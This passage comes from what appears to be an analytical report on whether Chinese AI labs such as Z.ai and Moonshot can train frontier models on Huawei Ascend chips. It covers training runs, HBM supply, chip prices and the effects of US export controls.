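Those 128 processors were probably only 64 complete 910Cs. The researchers list each one as having 64 GB of memory, half of a 910C's 128 GB, so they seem to be counting the two halves of each 910C separately. Other reports of Ascend clusters may do the same, in which case a "10,000-chip" cluster could contain 5,000 complete 910Cs.

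ModelBest's BitCPM-CANN is weaker evidence that a frontier model can be trained on Ascend. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) lists it among five models trained on Chinese chips, along with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-Image. Its name refers to Huawei's CANN software, which suggests that the chips were Ascend. ModelBest specialises in models small enough for phones and laptops, and its earlier BitCPM4 models had at most a billion parameters. Training a model that size tests the kernels and numerical precision but doesn't need a cluster of thousands of chips.

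Shen wrote on 17 June that none of China's top models were known to have been pre-trained on Chinese chips. Less than two weeks later, Meituan announced a model that had been.

### LongCat-2.0

Meituan's LongCat-2.0 has 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active. Meituan's model card, *LongCat-2.0*, reports pre-training on more than 35 trillion tokens with no rollbacks or irrecoverable loss spikes. Meituan trained and ran the model on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese-made processors, according to The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*. Pre-training took more than a month, according to Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), which summarizes Meituan's own account.

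This is the strongest evidence that Chinese hardware can support pre-training at the scale Z.ai and Moonshot need. The model was also good, though not the best available. Gordon (2026), in *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*, puts it level with OpenAI and Anthropic releases from February, about five months earlier. Meituan reported a score of 59.5 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, compared with 58.6 for GPT-5.5 and 69.2 for Claude Opus 4.8.

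**Meituan has not said who made the chips.** In its model card, it describes them only as "AI ASIC superpods". An ASIC is a chip designed for a particular kind of work. Caixin's *Meituan Open-Sources 1.6-Trillion-Parameter AI Model Built on Chinese Chips* (2026) reports that Huawei, Moore Threads and MetaX confirmed that their hardware supports LongCat-2.0, but this refers only to running the finished model.

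Several clues point to the Ascend 910C. Tabbit says Meituan acknowledged HCCL, Huawei's communication library. In *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, xyzlabs says each processor had 64 GB of memory, as much as half a 910C has. Tabbit also describes groups of up to 48 machines. With eight 910Cs per machine, that would be 384 chips, the size of Huawei's largest 910C SuperPoD. Meituan therefore very likely used Ascend chips, but neither company has confirmed it.

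xyzlabs, citing a Chinese article, gives a share of peak speed of more than 30 per cent, after improvements that raised it 1.5-fold. This can be checked against Meituan's other figures. Training 48 billion active parameters on 35 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁵ operations. Meituan puts pre-training at "millions of accelerator-days". If that means two million, each processor averaged 58 trillion useful operations a second. That is about 16 per cent of the peak of half a 910C, or 8 per cent if Meituan was counting whole packages.

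The 30 per cent figure probably describes the system at its best. The average over the whole run would be lower because it includes restarts, idle chips and the time before the improvements. That average is probably the better guide for planning a run on similar hardware. The formula leaves out some of the arithmetic needed for long texts.

To improve reliability, Meituan used software that checked for flipped bits, rerouted traffic around broken links, and tested repaired links under load before using them again. It also made calculations deterministic, so that the same inputs always gave exactly the same result. Engineers could then repeat a calculation and treat any difference as a fault. Meituan says it cut daily failures by more than 70 per cent, but doesn't say how many there were before. In the example above, a 70 per cent reduction in failures on 50,000 chips raises useful time from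 52 to 82 per cent.

### More runs on Chinese chips

In early December 2026, China Telecom released Xing4.1-Preview, which has 285 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active. Chi and Xu, citing media reports, write that the company trained it entirely on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs, starting with pre-training. For three days in late November, China Telecom had also livestreamed the status of more than 8,000 Ascend cards during training. The livestream didn't hide failures, which makes it modest but unusual evidence of stability, since companies normally publish only the finished result.

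Chi and Xu report that ByteDance has confirmed that it pre-trained its Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips, but they do not name the chipmaker.

In the table, a dash means that the sources give no figure.

| Model | Parameters | Stage | Chips | Share of peak | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra | 135 billion, dense | Pre-training and post-training | 8,192 Ascends | – | Huawei |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | 718 billion | Pre-training and post-training | About 6,000 Ascends | 30.0% | Huawei |
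| DeepSeek R2 | – | Failed training run | Ascends | – | *Financial Times*, unnamed sources |
| TeleChat3, largest version | 1.1 trillion | All stages | 8,192 Ascends | – | China Telecom and Huawei |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | Continued pre-training and fine-tuning | At least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs | 34.2% | Shenzhen government; *SLAI T-Rex* for the share |
| BitCPM-CANN | – | – | Probably Ascends | – | Shen |
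| LongCat-2.0 | 1.6 trillion | All stages | 50,000 Chinese chips of an unnamed make | Over 30%, second-hand | Meituan; xyzlabs for the share |
| Xing4.1-Preview | 285 billion | All stages | 8,192 Ascend 910Cs | – | Media reports cited by Chi and Xu |
| Seed-OSS | – | Pre-training | Chinese chips of an unnamed make | – | ByteDance, according to Chi and Xu |

### What a 3-trillion-parameter model would need

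Z.ai's delayed GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters. Moonshot has not disclosed Kimi K4's size, but it planned a model significantly larger than the 2.8-trillion-parameter K3. The same calculation therefore gives a rough lower limit for both.

At 16 bytes per parameter, 3 trillion parameters take up 48,000 GB during training, which would fill the memory of 375 Ascend 910Cs or of 500 950DTs with 96 GB each. Finishing the training in a reasonable time requires far more chips than that.

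Neither lab has published how many parameters its next model will activate. If 70 billion are active, close to the 66 billion in MiniMax's similarly large M4, and the lab trains on 35 trillion tokens, as Meituan did, the run would take about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. The table shows how long that would take without failures if the 950DT, like most chips, does 16-bit arithmetic at half its 8-bit speed.

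| Cluster | Arithmetic | Share of peak | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 Ascend 910Cs | 16-bit | 30% | 76 |
| 10,000 Ascend 910Cs | 16-bit | 11.67% | 194 |
| 10,000 Ascend 950DTs | 8-bit | 30% | 62 |
| 10,000 Ascend 950DTs | 16-bit | 30% | 123 |
| 333 Nvidia B200s, the most a foreign data centre may provide without a licence | 8-bit | 30% | 378 |

A run of 76 days is feasible, and Z.ai reportedly already has several clusters of more than 10,000 Chinese chips. Failures at the rate assumed earlier would extend the run to 86 days. Poor software would extend it much further, to more than six months at the 11.67 per cent with which the researchers in Shenzhen started.

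The newer 950DT helps only if the lab trains in 8-bit numbers, because in 16-bit arithmetic it is slower than the 910C, which has two processors in one package. Since 8-bit numbers are less precise, the lab would have to recheck its training method on the new hardware. None of the large Ascend runs with a published share of peak speed used the 950DT.

Both labs would also need kernels for the backward pass, the part of each training step that calculates gradients. Their existing Ascend software does not include these kernels because inference does not use them. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose attention uses only a selection of earlier tokens, the backward kernel for attention took 17 per cent of the chips' computing time, more than any other operation. GLM-5 uses similar attention, so Z.ai could probably reuse some of the work on that kernel if GLM-5.5 does too. Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention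 is different, and Huawei's training tests used only a shortened version of K3.

Moving GLM-5.5 to Ascend now would be awkward. If Z.ai is partway through training it on Nvidia chips, it would have to convert the partly trained model and then show that training continues in the same way on Ascend. Liu and colleagues' search for the weight-decay error gives an idea of the work involved. Z.ai may finish sooner if it stays on whatever chips it is using.

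Moonshot may have more freedom with K4. If it has not begun the main training run, it can still choose the number and width of the layers to suit Ascend, as Huawei did with Pangu. But it has little experience with the chips, and a design mistake would last for the whole run.

### Which stages could move first

Generating attempts for reinforcement learning is the easiest part of training to move to Ascend, because both labs' models already run on it. But if the parameter updates stay on Nvidia chips, the two platforms may calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, and reinforcement learning depends on how likely the model was to produce each token. Z.ai has seen small numerical differences ruin a reinforcement learning run within a few steps. A lab would probably have to recalculate the probabilities on the Nvidia chips or correct for the differences, which would use up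 some of the time it saved.

Fine-tuning could move to Ascend next. The work on DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows that about a thousand 910Cs are enough to update every parameter of a model more than half the size of K3. Fine-tuning runs are short, so a failure loses less work, and the lab can restart from the pre-trained model.

Running all of reinforcement learning on Ascend is less well tested at this scale. The researchers in Shenzhen left it for future work, although Feng reports that the city's government described their project as letting the model "self-reflect". Huawei has reported complete training on Ascend, and Meituan has reported it on unnamed Chinese chips. But Z.ai and Moonshot would have to make reinforcement learning work with long programming tasks, where attempts finish at very different times and chips can sit idle until the slowest attempt is done.

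Pre-training a flagship model is likely to be the last job that labs move to Ascend. A lab could prepare by pre-training a smaller model on the same cluster, ideally one with the same kinds of layers as the flagship. A model with 17 billion active parameters, like Xing4.1-Preview, takes about a quarter as much arithmetic per token as one with 70 billion. The smaller run would expose most of the faults in the kernels and the network, and the lab would learn how often its chips fail before risking months of work on them.

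## How many Ascend chips can the two labs expect to get?

No source reports Z.ai or Moonshot ordering Ascend chips, so any estimate has to be based on Huawei's output and demand from other buyers. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, but only about 320,000 of them are 950DTs, the version meant for decode and training. DeepSeek reportedly wants half that number for a single site. Z.ai and Moonshot could probably get the 10,000 or so chips needed for one large training run, if they can pay for them, but replacing all their Nvidia capacity would be much harder.

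### From wafer to finished chip

A chip factory prints circuits onto a silicon wafer 300 millimetres across and cuts it into rectangles called dies. The 910C and the 950 each contain two processor dies. A memory company makes the HBM separately, and a packaging plant mounts the processors and memory on a densely wired base. A fault in packaging can waste all the good parts that went into the chip.

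Huawei relies mainly on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, for the processor dies. US controls stop SMIC from buying the most advanced machines for printing circuits, so it prints its finest patterns in several passes on older machines. This takes longer, costs more and makes errors more likely. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as the process that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, will use for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

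Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect, and one defect can ruin a whole die. If defects fall at random, the share of good dies is exp(−*D* × *A*), where *D* is the number of defects per square millimetre and *A* is the die's area. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone chip with a yield of 70 per cent. At the same defect density, 18 per cent of the 910C's 665-square-millimetre dies would work, compared with 35 per cent of the 950's 400-square-millimetre dies. Ignoring waste at the edges, a wafer would yield about 19 good dies for the 910C or 62 for the 950. This is probably why Huawei made the newer dies smaller.

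Huawei would still have enough processors with yields this poor. If a fifth of the chips fail in packaging, each wafer gives about 25 finished 950s, so making the 1.07 million that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would take roughly 3,600 wafers a month. That is 6 per cent of the 60,000 advanced wafers a month that Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) forecast SMIC would be able to process in 2026, in the SemiAnalysis article *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. They also described new plants that they believe Huawei owns and runs, and cited reports that these could together outproduce SMIC in 2026.

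Those forecasts date from September 2025, and competition for SMIC's wafers has probably grown since. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters report, says SMIC has faced limits on expanding its output. In November Reuters also reported that TSMC had suspended some advanced orders from Chinese chip designers because of tighter US rules. Designers who lose access to TSMC have few options besides SMIC.

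### The memory shortage

The United States announced controls on HBM sales to China on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of that month. Samsung sent 7 million stacks to China between those dates, according to Patel and colleagues. They put China's total purchases at 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs with eight stacks each. Huawei has been using up that stockpile since.

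Chinese companies have found HBM hard to make. One bad layer can spoil a whole stack. If each layer had a 98 per cent chance of success, 85 per cent of eight-layer stacks would work, but only 78 per cent of twelve-layer ones. Epoch AI suspects that the 950DT comes with 96 GB of memory instead of the announced 144 GB because CXMT, the memory maker, can mass-produce eight-layer stacks more easily than twelve-layer ones.

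Sources disagree on how much HBM China now makes. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making it in volume, and that Huawei had not named the source of the HBM in its products. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* describes trial runs of a more advanced type, with mass production possible in 2027. Huawei also plans to present an HBM design with data connections twice as dense as those in the chips Samsung and SK hynix now mass-produce, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026). Huawei's design will not ease the shortage until someone can manufacture it in volume.

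*HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026), citing an article in The Information, reports that HBM is so scarce that Huawei has told some customers to find their own. Smugglers bring it into China through Hong Kong and inside decoy processors. A broker in Shenzhen quoted about $4,000, presumably for one stack. At that price, the four stacks in a 950DT would cost about $16,000, excluding the processor.

### Epoch AI's estimate

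Epoch AI worked out Huawei's output by asking how many chips each source of memory could support.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| 910C | Remaining foreign stockpile, which smuggling in 2025 helped to preserve | 430,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 240,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

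Epoch AI compared Huawei's output with Nvidia's by converting each chip into H100s according to its peak arithmetic speed. Huawei's 1.5 million chips are equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, and the 5.9 million that Nvidia is expected to make are equivalent to 23 million. Huawei's output is therefore 3.8 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent at the top of Epoch AI's range. That is still nearly nine times the computing power xAI's Colossus had when it opened.

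The *Wall Street Journal* has reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, which matches Epoch AI's figure. The match adds only limited support, because Epoch AI took its number of 950PRs, 750,000, from a press report of Huawei's own plans. The smuggling figures are even less reliable, because Epoch AI inferred them from unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors and assumed a price of $15 per gigabyte. It calls the result highly speculative. If the distributors charged close to the Shenzhen broker's price, the same revenue would represent far less memory.

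Without foreign HBM or the 950PR's slower memory, Huawei's output would be about half a per cent of Nvidia's in 2026, rising to about 1 per cent in 2028. This assumes that CXMT increases its monthly HBM wafer starts from 30,000 at the end of 2026 to 100,000 two years later. Measured by memory bandwidth, which matters more for decode, Huawei's output would be 1.4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2 per cent in 2028. Smuggling could raise Huawei's output, but even with ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese-made HBM in 2028, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would reach only 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

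Epoch AI also expects Ascend chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. The Ascend 970, expected in late 2028, should be the first to approach Nvidia's B200, which came out in late 2024. SMIC cannot print much smaller transistors before then, so Huawei has to put more or larger dies into each package, and those are harder to make without defects.

### Why SemiAnalysis expected fewer chips

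Patel and colleagues were much more pessimistic about 2026. They expected Huawei to make fewer than a million Ascend chips unless it got more foreign HBM, and they thought CXMT would produce only enough HBM for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs.

The two forecasts are closer than their totals suggest. Patel and colleagues expected the foreign stockpile to run out by the end of 2025, while Epoch AI thinks some was left for 2026. Patel and colleagues also dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, ten days before Huawei announced the 950PR, which uses it and makes up half of Epoch AI's total. Epoch AI is more pessimistic about Chinese-made HBM alone. Its 240,000 950DTs need 23 million gigabytes, while Patel and colleagues' 250,000 910Cs need 32 million. The difference is partly because Epoch AI assumes a quarter of CXMT's HBM goes to Huawei's competitors.

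The estimate for the 950DT is the most important one for Z.ai and Moonshot, and the easiest to doubt. If Downing is right that no Chinese company makes HBM in volume, most of the 240,000 chips with Chinese memory may not arrive in 2026. The 910C has a better record in training, but Huawei may not be able to make many more once it runs out of the old HBM. A lab that starts buying now may therefore have to train on the 950DT, although there is less published experience with it.

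### DeepSeek's order

In September Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). DeepSeek wants the chips for inference and has no current plans to train on them. Delivery could take more than a year because supply is limited, according to CBINEWS's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026).

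The order is usually valued at $2.56 billion, or $16,000 a chip, but **this is probably too low**. The figure comes from AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026), an AI-drafted summary of a Taiwanese news article. That same month, China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) reported, citing Reuters, that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for a 950DT card, 20 to 50 per cent more than two months earlier. Even the July price was therefore at least $24,800.

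| Price per 950DT | Basis | Cost of 160,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $16,000 | AsiaAI.FYI | $2.56 billion |
| $20,000 | Epoch AI's assumption | $3.20 billion |
| $37,255 | Huawei's quoted price in September, according to Reuters | $5.96 billion |

None of the reports explains why the price is lower. DeepSeek may have negotiated a discount for such a large order. The price could also exclude parts of the card, or even the HBM if DeepSeek supplies it.

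At the announced 1 PFLOPS of 8-bit arithmetic per chip, the 160,000 chips ordered have the same peak computing power as about 35,600 B200s, which have 4.5 PFLOPS each. At the lower speeds on Huawei's product pages, they are equivalent to between 28,000 and 33,000 B200s. But DeepSeek plans to use the chips for inference, and by memory bandwidth they match 80,000 B200s, since each Ascend chip has half the bandwidth of a B200.

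According to AI钦天监, ByteDance planned to install about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia with a partner, at a hardware cost of more than $2.5 billion. Those chips would have almost exactly the same peak computing power as DeepSeek's whole order. At Huawei's September price, DeepSeek would pay more than twice as much for the cards alone.

### A large share of a small market

Bernstein forecasts that Huawei will have more than half of China's AI chip market in 2026 and Nvidia about 8 per cent. Huawei could have that share even if Chinese labs remain badly short of computing, because US and Chinese restrictions have kept most of Nvidia's chips out of the market. The forecast also excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

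If Huawei's 880,000 H100 equivalents were exactly half of the computing power sold in China, the whole market would be 1.76 million, less than 8 per cent of what Nvidia makes in a year. DeepSeek's order, one of the largest known for Huawei's chips, is equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, which Nvidia produces in less than a day and a half. If Bernstein measures the market in money, rising prices could increase Huawei's share without giving anyone more computing power.

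### Who is ahead of Z.ai and Moonshot

The largest buyers, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, had already paid deposits for Huawei's new chips by April 2026, according to media reports that AI钦天监 cites. In December Reuters reported that all three were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese chips because of the US rule. They were waiting to see how strictly the United States would enforce the rule before deciding how much to move. AsiaOne gives figures only for Tencent, which had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips and was considering moving up to half of its budget for Nvidia chips and related hardware.

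Half of Tencent's 30 billion yuan would buy 60,000 950DTs at the September price. Together with DeepSeek's order, that would use up 220,000 of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects in 2026. The remaining 100,000 would have to cover Z.ai, Moonshot, ByteDance, Alibaba, China Telecom, Huawei's own cloud and Huawei's customers abroad. But Tencent will spend some of the money on other chips, and HBM output should grow in 2027.

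But Huawei's next chip will also need more memory. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) reports that the 960DT, due in the first quarter of 2027, has 288 GB, three times the 96 GB in one version of the 950DT. The HBM in 320,000 of those 950DTs would be enough for only about 107,000 960DTs.

Even DeepSeek, which has worked more closely with Huawei than either lab is known to have, has had to wait for Ascend chips. CBINEWS reports that a shortage of computing power limited DeepSeek's V4-Pro service, and that the company expected to cut the model's price substantially once Ascend 950 systems arrived in large numbers. DeepSeek also wants chips for training. Its founder, Liang, told investors that he expected Huawei to begin delivering them as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S.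 Export Controls*.

Z.ai is probably better placed than Moonshot to get Ascend chips. It has worked with Huawei since 2025, already has a data centre full of Chinese chips, and can hardly buy from Nvidia because of the Entity List. As of late November, Moonshot was reportedly still only planning to approach Chinese chipmakers. Huawei has a reason to supply both labs ahead of larger customers, because leading labs find weaknesses in its software that ordinary users never encounter.

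A cluster for one training run would take little of Huawei's output. If DeepSeek's deliveries take a year, they average about 13,000 chips a month, so diverting 10,000 of them would delay DeepSeek by about three weeks. Price may be the larger obstacle. At 250,000 yuan each, 10,000 cards cost 2.5 billion yuan ($373 million), a quarter of the 10 billion yuan that Verdict gave as Z.ai's funding in 2025.

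Serving customers would be harder, because it requires chips for as long as the model is popular. A lab could need fewer of the scarce 950DTs if it used the more plentiful 950PR for prefill. Z.ai's serving system already separates prefill from decode.

### What the higher price does to the cost of inference

At the September price, the 950DT loses much of its cost advantage. With the other assumptions of the earlier comparison unchanged, it costs about $1.49 an hour, or 64 per cent as much as a B300 in the United States. If it had half the B300's throughput, its tokens would cost 28 per cent more than the B300's, whereas at the 950PR's price they would cost 40 per cent less.

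The 950DT still needs only 14 per cent of a B300's throughput to break even against the $10.50 an hour implied by the Nvidia servers in Qingyang. Huawei's price increases are painful, but they do not make the switch uneconomic for a lab that cannot get Nvidia chips at normal prices.

Buying from other Chinese chipmakers would do little to avoid these increases. Cambricon raised the indicated price of its next chip, tentatively called the 690, by 20 to 30 per cent over the same two months, and MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX raised their prices by similar amounts. Reuters' *Exclusive-China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) attributes the increases to the soaring cost of HBM.

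### Renting, and other Chinese chips

The labs could avoid the purchase price by renting chips. Huawei's cloud was due to start offering Ascend 950 clusters in China in the autumn. But cloud companies have to wait for the same chips, and Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance also need them for their own models. Reuters's sources expect Chinese cloud companies' total investment in AI to slow, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in November that the company might lower its long-term target for data-centre capacity. The labs may therefore find less new capacity to rent than they had hoped.

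Alibaba's T-Head is the most substantial alternative to Huawei. It had delivered 470,000 processors by March, more than half the number of Ascends Huawei made in 2025, although T-Head's figure is a running total and doesn't account for the chips' speed. Alibaba plans to spend more on T-Head's chips and already rents them to other companies through its cloud. Moonshot could be one of those customers, since Alibaba Cloud announced support for Kimi K3 when Moonshot released the weights.

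Cambricon and Enflame have closer ties to other buyers. ByteDance is a long-standing Cambricon customer and plans to keep buying from it while spending more on its own chips. Tencent backs Enflame and accounted for about 84 per cent of Enflame's revenue in 2025, so an outside lab would probably have to wait for chips that Tencent did not want.

All these companies also compete with Huawei for CXMT's memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei's share of that memory to fall from 75 per cent in 2026 to 65 per cent in 2028 as the other companies expand, so their chips will replace some of those Huawei cannot make for the labs. Z.ai can use different makers' chips for inference because it has already adapted GLM-5 to chips from seven companies. For pre-training, a lab would still want thousands of identical chips delivered at about the same time.

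## Do the curbs slow Chinese AI or strengthen Huawei?

The November rule will probably slow Z.ai and Moonshot in 2027, because Huawei cannot make enough chips to replace the Nvidia computing power they lose. It may also strengthen Huawei over several years, mainly by giving skilled engineers a reason to improve its software. American officials stress the delay, while Nvidia and Huawei stress the benefit to Huawei.

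### The case that the curbs cost Chinese labs time

Since 2018 the US government's stated aims have been to limit China's ability to make advanced chips and its access to the computing and AI applications that depend on them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. BIS presents its restrictions on data centres as a way to stop customers from getting around earlier controls by renting chips, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). The same rule also targets chipmaking. Morrison Foerster note that it leaves contract chipmakers fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer falls outside the controls.

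Feith, a former National Security Council official, told a Senate committee in June that export controls were important for preserving America's technological, economic and national-security advantages (Feith, 2026). A speaker at a media briefing by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, gave a practical argument for the controls, saying that leading AI requires very large numbers of chips and that China is not good at making them.

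Some of the best evidence for this view comes from Chinese labs. According to leaked minutes of a May 2026 investor meeting, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attributed every difference between Chinese and American AI, including talent, to computing power. Zhang reports in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* that the minutes put the largest models at roughly 800 billion active parameters and China's most advanced at tens of billions.

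Training a model with 800 billion active parameters on 35 trillion tokens would take about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations. A cluster of 10,000 Ascend 910Cs running at 30 per cent of peak speed would need almost two and a half years. Finishing in three months would take about 95,000 chips, more than a fifth of the 910Cs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

DeepSeek has not confirmed the minutes. Fan and Li (2026) report in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that the company suspended a second funding round days after the remarks spread online. That suggests the leak mattered to DeepSeek, but it doesn't prove the wording was accurate. Liang also had a reason to stress the shortage of computing power to investors, since their money would help pay for more.

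Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, has similarly complained that American labs had 10 to 100 times as much computing power as Chinese labs, which used most of theirs to meet daily demand, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. If a lab in that position loses chips, it has to cut its research or turn customers away.

Critics reply that Chinese companies keep finding ways around the controls. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, from a Washington think tank, describes how American officials underestimated what labs could do with large numbers of weaker chips. In September 2023, Huawei released a phone whose Chinese-made processor was more advanced than the controls were meant to allow. The DeepSeek minutes claim that about a twentieth of the computing power used by American labs was enough to get comparable results.

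But efficient methods developed in China also spread abroad. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025), by Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, credits the chip shortage with encouraging several of these methods. One was DeepSeek's GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. An OpenAI research lead said GRPO had sped up reinforcement learning research at most American labs. If both sides use the same methods, the side with more chips still has an advantage.

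Even supporters of the controls expect only a delay. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* argues that the controls can at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts. For the controls to succeed, the United States would have to prevent large-scale smuggling and keep Huawei and SMIC from offering a viable alternative to Nvidia's chips.

American policy has not consistently followed this view. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* found "mixed signals" in January 2026, when the government reopened H200 sales to China while members of Congress considered limits on renting chips remotely.

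### The case that they strengthen Huawei

According to Fortune (2025), Nvidia argues that restricting sales will only push Chinese developers towards domestic chips. The company has lobbied hard against the controls and has an obvious financial interest. In October 2025 Jensen Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero, and that no policymaker could think this was a good idea (Fortune, 2025). He later told CNBC that Nvidia had "largely conceded" the market to Huawei, according to eWeek's *Jensen Huang*.

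Huawei's chairman has thanked the United States for encouraging Chinese companies to invest in their own technology. Tom's Hardware explains that customers who can't get Nvidia chips buy weaker Chinese ones, and the makers spend the revenue on research. Huawei benefits if American officials conclude that the controls are futile, so the chairman's statement is not neutral evidence.

A 2025 pause in sales of Nvidia's H20 is a better test. Geopolitechs' *China’s Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift* reports that while the US held up shipments, Chinese chipmakers improved their inference chips, some by adding memory and others by supporting more models. Most large Chinese companies still preferred Nvidia that July because they had spent years building AI tools on its software (Taipei Times, 2025). By December 2026, DeepSeek was serving customers on the Ascend 950DT and had published much of the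 software that others would need to do the same.

ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba are reportedly moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese chips, the clearest sign that the November rule itself helps Huawei.

Ma Jihua, an industry analyst, expects money from inference to help fund better training chips. Chen reports that China's daily token consumption reached about 500 trillion in June 2026, nearly four times the figure six months earlier. Ma also acknowledged, in a state-run newspaper, that the restrictions had raised costs and that closer cooperation between chipmakers and labs might not close the computing gap quickly.

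**In the short term, however, Huawei is limited more by chip supply than by demand.** If Moonshot buys 10,000 950DTs, another customer waits longer. New customers can push up the price, but HBM is so expensive that some of the extra money goes to memory suppliers.

Nvidia's argument also leaves out the controls on chipmaking. Restrictions on Nvidia's sales send customers to Huawei, but restrictions on SMIC's equipment and on foreign HBM limit how many chips Huawei can make. The controls as a whole may therefore hold Huawei back even if the sales restrictions help it.

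Software does not have this supply problem. Once an engineer has written a good training kernel, it can run on every suitable Ascend chip with almost no extra work. If Moonshot published kernels for training Kimi Delta Attention, for example, Huawei could offer them to every later customer with a similar model. The argument about engineers is therefore stronger than the argument about revenue.

The curbs could also help Huawei in the long run. Geopolitechs argues that if China develops a complete set of its own chips and software, it will permanently rely less on foreign technology, even if the US later relaxes the controls.

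Hugging Face finds that tighter controls have coincided with faster Chinese chip development. That does not show how much the controls contributed, because demand for AI chips rose sharply over the same period. In 2014, long before the US restricted AI chips, China had also set a goal of leading the world in semiconductors by 2030.

### Why the two labs are turning to Chinese chips

US rules affected Z.ai earlier than Moonshot. From January 2025, the Entity List made it very hard for Z.ai to buy American chips, and by August it had announced that its models worked on Ascend. Moonshot could still rent Nvidia chips and used them for Kimi K3. Reports that it planned to approach Chinese chipmakers appeared only after the November rule.

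Chinese officials were also pushing companies away from Nvidia. The US began licensing some sales again in August 2025, but Chinese regulators then reportedly told companies not to buy the chips. Beijing was therefore partly responsible for Nvidia's fall to zero, which Huang blamed on American policy. Pressure from Beijing may help explain why Z.ai filled its own data centre with Chinese chips, although no source reports an order to do so. It explains much less about Moonshot, which got most of its Nvidia computing abroad.

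Price was evidently not enough to make Moonshot switch to Ascend, since it still tried to rent $150 million worth of Blackwell chips. At Huawei's September price, a 950DT costs about $1.49 an hour to own and run. Renting a B300 costs $7.19 an hour, according to an index cited by The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). On these figures, the Ascend chip would be cheaper for the same work if it did just over a fifth as much per hour as a B300. But the rental price also covers the operator's staff and profit, and a lab that buys chips must pay in advance and keep them busy.

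Better Ascend software has made switching easier for both labs, but it doesn't seem to have led either to give up Nvidia. DeepSeek published its first Ascend tools in September, and Moonshot was looking for Nvidia clusters in Europe weeks later. According to the leaked minutes, DeepSeek expected the remaining problems with Huawei's software and tools to be mostly solved within a year.

The November rule is the most likely reason for Moonshot's change of plan. For Z.ai, the Entity List and Beijing's pressure came before the rule, and the available evidence isn't enough to separate their effects.

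### What would have happened without the November rule?

Z.ai had been moving inference to Chinese chips for months before the rule and would almost certainly have continued without it. The rule probably matters more for training GLM-5.5, if Z.ai was renting Nvidia chips for that.

Moonshot would probably have gone ahead with the Indonesian deal and trained Kimi K4 mainly on Nvidia chips. It would have had little reason to spend scarce engineering time on training software for Ascend.

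Huawei would probably have sold about as many chips in 2026 without the rule, because memory supply already limited its output. The rule should affect Huawei later, through budgets like Tencent's and software that labs would not otherwise have written.

The lost Nvidia capacity may also be hard to recover. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres are sounding out American customers to replace Chinese ones. If those customers sign long contracts, a Chinese lab that later gets access under a licence may find the chips already taken.

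### How far behind are Chinese models?

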